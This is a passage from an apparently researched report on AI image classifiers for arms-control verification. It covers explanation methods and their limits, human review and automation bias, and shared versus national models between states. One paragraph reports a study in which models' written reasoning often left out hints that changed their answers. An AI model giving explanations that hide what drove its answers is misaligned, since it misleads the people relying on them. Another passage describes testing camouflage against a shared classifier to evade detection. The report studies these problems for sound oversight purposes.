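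SHAP, the most widely used version of the method, typically averages over a sample of training images. If half the sample shows empty ground and half shows long vehicles without fences, the vehicle gets a quarter of the credit and the fence gets three-quarters. The number of heavy trucks that developers include among the empty images can therefore change the explanation as well as the false alarm rate. A government that shows its partner these credits should also say which sample it used, so that the partner can try others.

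Real images also require a choice of how to divide them into segments, because a tile contains tens of thousands of pixels and far too many sets of them to try. Fifteen segments make 32,768 sets, which a computer can work through. When there are too many sets to try, the program has to sample them at random, and two runs on the same tile and model can then give the segments different credits.

Shapley values can still help in comparing classifiers. *IRASNet* (2024) measured the share of credit that went to background clutter when several networks recognised tanks in radar images. This share ranged from 0.36 for the network that depended most on clutter to 0.06 for the study's own network, while the share on the tank rose from 0.37 to 0.57. The shares depend on the background used in the calculation, but a drop that large is probably a real improvement.

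### When the methods disagree

Different explanation methods often give practitioners conflicting explanations of the same output. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work, and 21 said they often encountered such conflicts. In a separate study, in 86% of responses, participants either settled the conflicts by an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

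The same researchers measured disagreement on photographs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the features in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.90 between KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, and LIME, which hides segments of an image and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. It was 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Feature size may account for much of the difference, because LIME and KernelSHAP both hide segments and ranked the same ones, while the other two ranked individual pixels.

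*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many such conflicts are only apparent, because methods that use different baselines calculate different quantities and should not be expected to agree. It recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output and divide the image in the same way. This is sensible advice for developers, but it does not help an accused state much. If the accuser's map highlights the vehicle and the accused state's map highlights the fence, both may be correct for their own baselines, and a third country would have no reason to prefer either.

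*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular feature attribution methods can fail at a basic task. The theorem covers methods with two properties that SHAP and Integrated Gradients share. First, the credits given to the features must add up to the difference between the model's score for the image and its average score for the background data. Second, if the model adds up separate effects, each feature must get the credit it would get alone.

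Suppose a government wants to use the credits to find out whether its classifier responds to the fence. The theorem shows that, for any credit the fence might receive, there is a model that responds to the fence and another that does not, with the fence receiving that same credit in both. This holds for any type of model flexible enough to include both, such as neural networks. A test based on the credits that is sure to catch at least 90% of the cases in which the model responds to the fence therefore cannot be guaranteed to clear more than 10% of the others. Answering at random, without looking at the model, could provide the same guarantee. The vehicle and fence example contains one such failure. Against the background with a long vehicle, the vehicle gets no credit, yet removing it from the tile changes the output from "launcher" to "no launcher".

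This is a worst case, and the networks that developers train might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues also proved that, for a very simple family of models, the sign of the credit is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. They then trained ten networks on each of three image collections (digits, clothing and small photographs) and tried to predict from the explanations how the networks would respond to changes. Every method they tried, including plain gradients and LIME, performed close to random guessing. The image test was severe because it treated each pixel as a feature, and one pixel seldom matters much. The test might be easier with whole vehicles or fences as features, but developers would need to show that before relying on the credits.

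### Changing the image and comparing it with others

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. Developers can check whether the classifier relies on the fence by changing the fence, running the model again and comparing the scores. An altered image that gets a different label is called a counterfactual. The table shows invented scores for four versions of the forest tile, with a threshold of 0.5.

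| Version of the tile | Score |
|---|---|
| Vehicle and fence | 0.93 |
| Vehicle without the fence | 0.35 |
| Fence without the vehicle | 0.04 |
| Neither | 0.01 |

The classifier flags the vehicle only when there is a fence beside it. The flag on this tile may still be right, but the government has learned that the classifier would probably miss the same launcher in open forest. Shapley values calculated from these four scores, with the empty tile as background, give the vehicle about two-thirds of the credit and the fence one-third. A reader could easily conclude from this split that the classifier mostly works as intended.

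The number of model runs needed grows quickly with the number of features tested. In an example from Bilodeau and colleagues, developers want at least a 90% chance of finding out whether changing ten features, such as ten pixels, by up to 5% can shift a model's output by more than 1%. This takes about 20,000 runs, provided the model doesn't react too sharply to small changes. By the same formula, a single feature takes only five runs. A computer can easily do 20,000 runs on one suspect tile, but analysts first have to choose a short list of features to test.

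The altered images must also look real. Painting over the fence with a flat green rectangle creates the same problem as occlusion. Developers can instead render the scene in a game engine, or photograph one of their own trucks, with and without the fence. Software that searches for the smallest change that reverses a label is less useful, because it often finds a faint pattern of noise that means nothing to a person. A list of meaningful edits that remove the flag would also help the other side hide a launcher.

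Similar training examples are easier to produce. The software records the output of one of the network's later layers for every training tile, then retrieves the tiles whose outputs are closest to that of the flagged tile. If the nearest five include two cranes mislabelled as launchers, the analyst has found a labelling error and a reason to doubt the flag. But the search returns matches even for a vehicle unlike any in the training data, so the software should also report how close the matches are. The tiles may also match because they show similar forest rather than a similar vehicle.

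### Features inside the network

Researchers also study the calculations between a network's input and its output, a field called mechanistic interpretability. They record the numbers that a middle layer produces for thousands of tiles and look for recurring patterns. If one pattern is strong on tiles with wheeled vehicles and weak elsewhere, they might name it "wheels". They then set the pattern to zero and check whether the launcher score falls. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a saliency map because it changes the calculation.

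However, the name is still a person's guess, and the same pattern may also respond to fence posts in images that nobody examined. The explanation may also be incomplete: if removing "wheels" lowers the score from 0.93 to 0.70, something else is enough to keep the tile above the threshold. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that these methods are not yet mature enough to produce conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept. A treaty partner with a reason to object would probably be harder to convince than those experts.

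### Reasons that a model writes

A vision-language model can give a reason in ordinary words, such as "the vehicle has eight axles and carries a long cylinder". This is the easiest to read of the explanations discussed here, but it may not describe how the model reached its answer, because training rewards text that people find convincing, whether or not it reflects the model's actual calculation.

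In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed a model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in about a quarter of those cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Both models are now old, and the questions were in text. Developers could repeat the test on newer models with satellite images by adding a caption such as "taken near a known missile base". If the caption changes the answer but the model's explanation mentions only the vehicle's axles, the explanation is incomplete.

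A stated reason can still be useful as a claim to check. If the reason is that the image shows eight axles, analysts should count the axles themselves, because vision-language models counted objects poorly in the tests on military sites.

### How retraining changes the explanation

Work by D'Amour and colleagues suggests that models that do equally well on a test can rely on different features, so retraining can change the explanation without changing the answer. Suppose every launcher in the training images stands beside a fence, and two equally accurate models both flag the same suspect tile. If one responds mainly to the vehicle and the other mainly to the fence, the correct explanation is different for each model.

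*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features tend to occur together and equally good models use them differently. A faithful ranking orders features by how much the model relies on them. A stable ranking is the same for equally good models, and a complete one always places one of any two features above the other. In the example, a faithful ranking must put the vehicle first for one model and the fence first for the other. A stable ranking must be the same for both models, so it can be faithful to both only if it leaves the two features unranked.

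The government therefore has to give up one of the three. Suppose it retrains the classifier ten times, all ten models flag the tile, and six give more credit to the vehicle and four to the fence. It can report the explanation of the model it actually uses, which is faithful but would probably change after the next update. It can average the credits over all ten models, which is more stable but describes no particular model. Or it can report that the training images do not determine which feature matters more. This is the most informative option for the developers, who would then know to collect images of launchers without fences and of fences without launchers.

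The unanimous flags don't show that the vehicle produced them, and nobody should present one model's map as the reason for ten models' agreement.

### Whether anyone needs an explanation

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can understand from the start, rather than opaque models explained afterwards. She rejects the common assumption that understandable models must be less accurate. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and its users cannot tell which. Marijan makes a similar point about surrogate models, which are simple models that developers fit to the outputs of a complicated one. They are approximations and may give only a snapshot of what the original does.

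Rudin's case for readable models is strongest for data that comes in meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous arrests. A satellite tile has no such columns, so a person or a program has to turn its pixels into lengths and axle counts before a readable rule can apply. Krishna and colleagues note that deep networks often achieve higher accuracy than simpler models. In the launcher search, lower accuracy means more missed launchers or more false flags, so a government that followed Rudin strictly might have a classifier that everyone could understand but that failed to find the launcher in the forest.

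An explanation is arguably unnecessary when the model is used only to show people where to look, but this holds only if they have an image they can read. Customs officers do not need to know how a dog smells drugs in a suitcase, because they open the suitcase. Similarly, if the classifier flags a tile and a sharper picture clearly shows a launcher, the government can base its accusation against its partner on the picture, and the reasons behind the score become irrelevant to the dispute. This is a good argument for the bomber count that Morić and Korda propose, since a sharp optical image can confirm what the radar software found.

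Radar images often do not meet that condition. *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) notes that a network's decisions are harder to understand for radar images than for optical ones, and that networks also use shadows and spots of interference. A trained analyst can interpret some of these features, but a diplomat from a third country probably cannot. If a launcher drives away before the clouds clear, the radar image may be the only evidence.

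Spectral sensors record brightness in many narrow bands of light, including bands that people cannot see. A classifier might use these bands to distinguish a camouflage net from living leaves of the same green. An ordinary photograph would not show the difference, but the accuser can plot the brightness of the suspect pixels against wavelength, next to reference curves for nets and leaves. The accused state can then measure its own samples for comparison.

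When software flags a pattern over time, there may be no single image that shows it. Suppose the software reviews 200 radar passes over a warhead storage site and reports unusual activity, though each image looks ordinary on its own. The government can instead list the dates on which vehicle tracks appeared, say two passes in ten during a normal month and nine in ten during the suspect one, and the other side can check the list against its own records. This works only if the software responded to something people can count. If it combined hundreds of faint changes into one score, the government has no comparable evidence to show.

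The argument also fails for the tiles the classifier does not flag. In the launcher example there are about 9,900 of these a day, and nobody opens most of them. Explaining each one would be pointless, but the government needs to know what makes the classifier miss launchers. It can find out by editing images of known launchers to remove fences, add snow and change the background.

An opaque classifier is therefore easiest to defend when it is used to search and people can then check its findings in a clear image. Without such an image, Rudin's advice applies more strongly, and the accusation should rest on a measurement or written rule that the other side can apply to the same data. Such a rule may miss launchers that a neural network would find, but the government can still run the network alongside it and use the extra flags to decide where to point a satellite next.

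## Having analysts check what the model flags

The usual response to an unreliable classifier is to have analysts review every detection, throw out the cranes and pass on only what looks like a launcher. Some division of labour like this is hard to avoid. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the data relevant to nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material, are growing too fast for people to review without algorithms. Review removes most false alarms, but it cannot recover launchers the model missed, because analysts open only the flagged tiles. Experiments also suggest that people working with a model can become worse at finding what it missed.

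### A review procedure

A monitoring agency could handle the daily flags in the launcher example in five steps:

1. Software puts the flagged tiles in a queue in random order and hides their scores. If the highest scores came first, analysts would expect the rest of the queue to be empty.
2. One analyst compares the tile with earlier images of the same place and answers "launcher", "no launcher" or "cannot tell".
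3. A second analyst does the same without knowing the first answer.
4. If either analyst thinks the tile may show a launcher, the agency requests a new and preferably sharper image.
5. Both analysts record their reasons, such as the vehicle's length and the tracks around it, along with the images they used and the time they took.

As with labels, the rule for combining two analysts' answers matters a lot. Suppose each analyst wrongly keeps 10% of the false flags and wrongly dismisses 10% of the real ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one analyst's suspicion is enough to keep a flag, the agency keeps 19% of the false flags and loses 1% of the real ones. If both must be suspicious, it keeps 1% of the false flags and loses 19% of the real ones. The first rule suits deciding whether to request another picture, and the second suits deciding whether to question the treaty partner. The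 two rules will differ less if the analysts tend to make the same mistakes.

The record should describe working conditions as well as reasons. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a paper on European law, considers how to prove in court that a person deferred too much to a machine in a particular case. Because this is difficult to test directly, the paper suggests that an expert review the person's working conditions. An agency could face a similar question about a flag that turned out to be wrong, and a log showing that the analyst cleared 100 tiles in ten minutes would do much to answer it.

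### The daily workload

The table applies this procedure to the 10,000 daily tiles, with the analysts' error rates from the example above and the lenient rule for requesting images. It assumes that each look takes three minutes, including writing down the reasons, and that the classifier detects 95% of launchers throughout.

| Classifier's false alarm rate | Flags a day | Analyst time for two looks | New images requested a day |
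|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 102 | 10.2 hours | 21 |
| 0.1% | 12 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 0.3 hours | 2 |

At a false alarm rate of 1%, the classifier may save no work at all. If each tile covers 100 metres by 100 metres, the whole area is 100 square kilometres, which is about what one analyst can review in a day by the Stanford HAI estimate. Checking every flag carefully twice would take longer than that. At 0.1%, the checks take about a seventh of an eight-hour day. This comparison is generous to the unaided analyst, who would have less than three seconds for each tile, but a classifier still needs a low false alarm rate to save analysts time.

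The 21 image requests may be a tighter limit than the analysts' hours, because an agency can hire more analysts but competes with other users for time on the highest-resolution satellites.

### The launchers that never reach the queue

Review can only remove flags. The share of launchers that the whole system finds is therefore

system detection rate = classifier's detection rate × share of real flags that the analysts keep

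If the classifier detects 95% of launchers and analysts confirm 99% of its correct flags, the system finds 94% of launchers. Better analysts could raise that to at most 95%. At the high threshold from the earlier example, where the classifier detects only half the launchers, even perfect analysts would find no more than half. Review therefore protects a government against false accusations, but it can't catch cheating that the classifier misses.

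Analysts can do better only by looking at tiles the model did not flag. If they check 100 of these at random each day, they would probably need months to find a launcher that stays in place. To have a 90% chance of finding it within 30 days, the agency would have to check about 1,000 unflagged tiles a day, assuming that an analyst who opens the right tile recognises the launcher three times in four.

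The workload depends on how long each tile takes to check. People needed about five seconds per image in a laboratory search task described below. At that speed, 1,000 tiles take 83 minutes. Satellite tiles are harder to read, and at 30 seconds each the same checks take more than eight hours, a full day's work. The analyst will see nothing on almost every tile, and there may be no launcher at all.

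Random checks also work only if a person can see what the model missed. Netting that hides a launcher from the classifier may hide it from the analyst too, so the agency would do better to spend some of the checking time on images from a different sensor, such as radar.

### How a model's errors affect its users

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. It leads people to overlook things the system did not flag (errors of omission) and to act on its wrong advice (errors of commission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is good.

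Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, have studied both kinds of mistake with safeguards work in mind. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which online participants had to decide whether an image contained a T with a perfectly centred crossbar. Each image showed ten letter shapes on a cloudy grey background, and the other shapes had crossbars slightly off centre. In four of the experiments, a blue box marked the shape that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. There was no model, and the researchers placed the boxes themselves so they could control how often the boxes were wrong.

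The 37 people who worked without boxes found about 74% of the targets. Another 208 people saw boxes that were correct between 50% and 95% of the time, depending on their group. Their overall accuracy rose with the accuracy of the boxes. But when the supposed model missed a target, they were less likely to find it than those who worked without boxes. People given poor boxes nearly always noticed when a box marked the wrong shape in an image without a target, while those given the most accurate boxes noticed less often.

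In a further experiment, 587 people saw different mixtures of errors. Even when all the errors in a group's images were missed targets, people noticed them less often than other groups noticed false alarms. Accuracy on images the model got wrong again tended to fall as the model's boxes improved, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that people overlook missed targets is therefore stronger than the evidence that a better model makes them careless.

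Users can check for a false alarm by looking inside the box, but to catch a missed target they have to search the whole image, which is the work the model was supposed to save. *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, by Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia, reports that participants often failed to find more than half of the targets the boxes had missed.

Professional analysts may be harder to mislead. The Sandia team also asked people to find cooling towers in photographs, with boxes that were right 80% of the time. Online participants were less accurate with wrong boxes than with no boxes. A small group of nuclear fuel specialists did no worse with wrong boxes than with none, and better with correct ones. But the group was small, and cooling towers are easy for a specialist to recognize. Analysts looking for an unfamiliar launcher might behave more like the online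 participants.

The laboratory task was also easier than real monitoring because targets appeared in 60% of the images. In the launcher example, with a 1% false alarm rate, fewer than 2% of the flags are real. Rare targets are hard to notice, and Matzen and colleagues cite earlier work in which users of systems prone to false alarms became less willing to act on the alarms. An analyst who has dismissed 50 cranes in a row may also dismiss a real launcher.

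The agency can therefore mix its randomly chosen unflagged tiles into the queue without marking them, so that analysts have to search every tile and cannot treat the absence of a flag as a hint. It can also insert a few old images of known launchers, much as labelling projects mix in tasks with known answers. Adding five a day to the 102 flags would raise the share of launcher tiles from about 2% to over 6%, and would let the agency measure how often analysts dismiss a real launcher. The analysts must not have seen these images before.

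Instructions may help too. In an experiment with 303 people, Matzen and colleagues told one group that images without a target were the most important to classify correctly. Accuracy improved on images where the boxes had missed a target, presumably because people searched the unmarked images more carefully before calling them empty.

Gastelum and colleagues advise developers to lower the threshold, arguing that people can easily dismiss false alarms but seldom notice misses. In the launcher example, moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches 0.3 more launchers a day and adds about 90 flags. Reviewing all of those flags twice takes nine hours in total, so each extra detection takes about 30 hours of analysts' time. A government worried about hidden missiles might gladly accept that, provided the longer queue doesn't make its analysts careless.

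### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias has contributed to deaths in military operations. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles played a part in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) cite these accidents in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* as a reason to study how people respond to AI in national security.

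In one experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly obscured aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The advice was described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. After advice from the AI, the predicted chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

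Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The result fits that explanation, but these rates also include changes made when the advice was right, which aren't mistakes.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 people of similar age and education who had done the same task in the earlier survey. In the rounds where the aircraft's features were visible enough to check, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey group in 9.0%, counting trials where the AI's advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the predicted rates were 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

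The cadets had received AI training, but they also differed from the public in other ways, and the two groups took the survey three years apart. Kahn and colleagues accept that they cannot prove the training caused the difference in results. Their experiment also could not measure errors of omission, which matter most in a search for hidden launchers, because the AI always gave an answer.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion to AI was much more common than excessive trust. These figures are probably too high. They say they counted cases where the AI contradicted a participant's first answer, but their 516 cadet trials are close to the total number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). If they counted all of those rounds, a cadet who was right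 from the start and had no reason to switch would count as having rejected correct advice.

The best evidence from working professionals comes from medicine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each one. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned an initially correct assessment. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

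In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own original judgement, so the analysts in the launcher procedure should answer before they see the model's score. The score may still change their minds, but the agency will have both answers on file and can check how often the change was for the worse.

The effort required also affects how people check a model's suggestions. In an experiment described in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions from an AI if correcting them took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. A monitoring agency can easily create the reverse problem by making it more work to accept the model's flag than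 to reject it. If "no launcher" takes one click and "launcher" requires a form and a satellite request, tired analysts will have a reason to choose "no launcher". Both answers should take the same amount of work.

### Showing analysts an explanation

Developers often hope that explanations will let users spot a wrong output, for example by noticing that a saliency map highlights a fence instead of a truck. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this with text tasks such as judging the sentiment of reviews and answering law school admission questions. People did better with an AI's help, but explanations didn't improve their performance further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

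Other results are less discouraging. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues had people solve mazes with a simulated AI and found that explanations reduced reliance on its wrong answers when they made the answers much easier to check. This fits the Sandia results, in which people could dismiss a wrong box at a glance. Matzen and colleagues also mention one of their earlier studies, in which boxes helped people more than other ways of displaying a model's output.

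For launchers, a useful explanation is therefore one the analyst can quickly check against the picture, such as a box around the vehicle with its measured length. A saliency map generally can't be checked as quickly, because the analyst still has to work out whether the highlighted patch is a launcher. The analyst may also take the colours as confirmation that it is. Citing a 2025 review, Kahn and colleagues warn that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

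It is unclear how much of this carries over to professional analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their real work found much weaker evidence of bias, or none. Even so, an agency should not count on explanations to improve its analysts' accuracy until it has tested them on its own analysts, including with some flags it knows to be wrong.

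### The dispute over automating imagery analysis

*Sensing the Threat*, published by SCSP, makes the strongest recent case for more automation. Shelby Pierson, a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the American government, wrote it as a personal view. Pierson wants software to do the first search of all imagery by default, leaving analysts to interpret what it finds. Agencies would have to justify any manual scanning as an exception. Pierson blames slow adoption on agencies that keep training images in separate classified compartments, approve a model once and then freeze it, and reward analysts for personal judgement, leaving them little reason to supervise a machine.

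There is good evidence that automation saves a great deal of labour. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army unit in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System (a program that combines imagery analysis with other data) matched the performance of an Iraq War targeting cell of more than 2,000. The missile-site search in southeastern China saved a similar proportion of time without losing accuracy. The Sandia experiments also show that even a mediocre model can improve people's overall accuracy.

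The claim that the technology is mature enough for machine-first search has less support. Pierson says models outperform human analysts at detection but gives no error rates. Pierson also concedes that precise identification needs detailed labels and that developers must keep updating them as the other side changes its equipment and camouflage, which is a technical problem as well as an institutional one.

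Pierson's main analogy is radiology, where software makes a first pass over a scan and the doctor makes the diagnosis. Matzen and colleagues cite studies of computer-aided detection in which accurate marks helped people find cancers in mammograms, but people were very likely to miss cancers the software had not marked.

*Arms control and EDT*, a chapter of an online course on non-proliferation, reports that most commentators prefer to keep AI as an assistant, because a model depends heavily on its training data and states may refuse to accept results from an opaque algorithm. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, argues that missile-warning software may detect a launch reliably but lack the political and military context needed to judge whether it is a real threat. Context also matters in treaty monitoring, where a correctly identified launcher may be in transit or already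 covered by a notification.

The evidence supports using people to check for false alarms, and gives some reason to think that training and experience make them better at it. It does not support treating human review as a general safeguard, because analysts who open only the flagged tiles will never see the launchers the classifier misses, even if their agency calls the classifier an assistant. The two camps are closer in this respect than they sound, since both would have software search and people judge.

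In practice, they differ over how much manual scanning should remain. Pierson's rule that agencies must justify it is reasonable for counting ships in busy ports, where another image will come tomorrow and few owners are hiding anything. Manual scanning is easy to justify in a search for undeclared launchers, because random scanning is the only check on what the classifier consistently misses. An agency under pressure to save labour would probably cut that random scanning first. Bombers need less of a compromise, because analysts can count them in every image of their bases and compare the total with the algorithm's.

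## Agreeing on a model between states and settling disputes over its output

Suppose the classifier flags the forest tile, two analysts independently see a launcher in it, and the launcher drives away before a sharper satellite can photograph it. The monitoring government wants to question its treaty partner. The partner will want to know how the flag arose, whether its own engineers can repeat the result, and what else the monitoring government's satellites and software can see. How much the monitoring government can tell its partner depends largely on who runs the model.

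### Who runs the model

Each state can run its own model, both can run one agreed model, or a third body can run one for them.

| Arrangement | Who can repeat a result | Who can inspect the data and code | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National models | Only the owner | Only the owner | Few, until the accuser has to show its evidence |
| One agreed model | Both states | Both states | Training images and the model's blind spots |
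| Third body | Its staff, and members that receive the images | Its staff, and experts that members admit | Whatever the members hand over |

National models are the default, because no treaty is likely to stop a government from running software on its own satellite images. If the accuser releases the image, the accused state can run its own model on it, but a different result proves little. Either state can keep retraining until a model gives the result it wants.

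Each side can rule out this kind of selection by giving the other a cryptographic hash of its model before any dispute. The hash is a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and it does not reveal the model. If a dispute arises, the state shows the model to an expert whom both sides trust, who recomputes the hash to check that the file is the same. The accuser can also hash its images every day and give the other side the hashes. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed a file since its hash was handed over, but not that an image was genuine to begin with.

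With an agreed model, both sides can rerun any result and inspect the training images, code and tests. But they first have to choose one model from many that would have done equally well, and share launcher images that may reveal what their satellites can do. The greater problem is that a state planning to cheat also gets a copy, which it can use to test ways of hiding its launchers. It can photograph them under different kinds of netting, run the pictures through the model and keep the first design that scores below the threshold. If each design had a 5% chance of working, 60 attempts would give a 95% chance of finding at least one that works.

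A low score from the agreed model should therefore never clear an accused state. The model is still useful as a test that the accuser cannot adjust after seeing the image, and an honest state can use it to find out in advance which of its cranes will be flagged. Each government could search with a secret national model and run the agreed one only on the flagged tiles it raises with its partner. If the national model flags a tile and the agreed one does not, the government can still ask about the tile, but it will need other evidence.

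A third body suits a treaty with many members, most of which have no reconnaissance satellites. The nearest existing example is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which has certified 307 of the 337 stations and laboratories planned for its monitoring network and lets its member states examine the same recordings. A body that searched for launchers would probably have to use commercial images, since governments are unlikely to share their best ones. All the members would then depend on one model, so a concealment method that worked against it would work against every member.

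### Transparency against security

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An agreement has to reveal enough for each side to detect cheating, but not so much that it shifts the balance of power. To verify that a weapon is absent from every base, for example, an inspector needs a list of the bases, which the other side could also use to choose targets. If a little more access would expose many weaknesses, states may prefer an arms race.

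In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman (2021) applied the idea to new technology. Monitoring that needs no consent avoids the trade-off, because a satellite would take the same pictures without a treaty. By this reasoning, a classifier that a government runs on its own images adds no new drawback to an agreement.

If Russia parked its launchers under their usual netting so that American developers could train a classifier on them, the classifier would also become better at finding Russian launchers in a war. Mobile launchers survive an attack mainly because the attacker does not know where they are. An honest state therefore has good reason to refuse to provide the examples that would help verification most, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

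For monitoring that needs consent, Vaynman emphasises "demonstrable control", the monitored state's ability to limit what the other side collects and to confirm that the limit holds. A host can control where an inspector walks but not where the inspector looks, whereas a mounted camera has a fixed view and resolution. Software that reported only the number of bombers at a base would limit collection in a similar way, provided that nobody kept the images.

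The monitoring state will want to keep its data as evidence. A year of radar images collected to count bombers also records which aircraft seldom fly and how fast crews can disperse them. Better software could extract this information later, even if no one can when the parties sign. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) makes this argument about treaties that would limit AI training. A monitored party has to consider what its adversary could infer from stored data with future systems. Better monitoring systems can therefore make agreement harder, because the monitored party restricts the data, which leaves more doubt about compliance and leads the other side to demand more access.

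Daley proposes designing monitoring so that the parties can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else. They would test what a monitoring channel reveals under repeated queries, limit how long anyone keeps the data, and give the inspected state records that it can audit. He accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that these rules cannot bind intelligence agencies working from other sources.

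Vaynman concluded that AI would on balance make agreements less likely. It speeds up analysis, but its unexpected failures make it less reliable, secrecy about algorithms makes control harder to demonstrate, and it helps states spoof sensors. Her conclusion applies more strongly to a shared system than to national ones. She also observed that states find it easier to understand the risks of a well-known or even outdated technology. Two governments might therefore do better with a small, published network than with the most accurate one available, though they would miss more launchers.

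The parties also have to agree on how much uncertainty they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number was based on seismology. The talks failed, and the treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which have since been the subject of some of the longest arguments over statistical evidence in arms control.

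### Soviet test yields in the 1980s

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons. Michael Krepon recalls in a 2011 post, listed in Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, that the treaty was stuck in the Senate under President Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1984 the administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were likely violations.

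Seismologists estimated the size of an explosion from the magnitude of its seismic waves:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

American seismologists knew the yields of tests in Nevada, so they could fit the constants a and b in the formula magnitude = a + b log₁₀(yield in kilotons). But the hot rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of the seismic waves than the old, cold rock beneath the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, so the same explosion produced a larger magnitude at Semipalatinsk. For example, suppose b is 0.75, and a is 4.10 for Nevada and 4.45 for Semipalatinsk, a difference roughly the size of the correction that seismologists were debating. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then have a magnitude of about 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 440 kilotons. A classifier trained on one country's bases and used on another's can make the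 same kind of systematic error.

Random error caused a second difficulty. Suppose the formula is right for the site and 95% of estimates fall within a factor of 1.5 of the true yield. If the Soviet Union had fired ten tests at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, about five of the estimates would still exceed it, and the largest would typically be a little over 200 kilotons. A government that quoted only the largest estimate would find a violation even though every test had complied.

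In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with the limit. The same year, the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each set off a nuclear explosion at its own test site while scientists from the other side took measurements. The American team lowered a cable into a hole near the device. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the team could calculate the yield from the speed at which it shortened, without data from distant seismic stations. Seismologists could then compare a measured yield at the Soviet site with the magnitude recorded abroad.

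Two years later the governments signed a new protocol that allowed on-site measurement of the larger tests, and the treaty entered into force in December 1990. One explosion at each site is a very small sample, but the results were persuasive because scientists from both countries had made the measurements themselves, and because relations had improved enough for each government to let the other in. This case fits Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles to verification have been political, since the technical dispute had an answer well before the governments accepted it.

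### The Kara Sea in 1997

On 16 August 1997, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near the Russian test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Some American officials suspected a nuclear test, partly because they had seen activity at the site, and newspapers reported their suspicion before the end of the month.

Further analysis placed the event beneath the Kara Sea, roughly 130 kilometres from the test site. Seismologists also found a weaker shock from the same area about four hours later, which is common after an earthquake and hard to explain as part of a secret test. In November, a panel of outside experts advising the CIA concluded that the event had not been nuclear.

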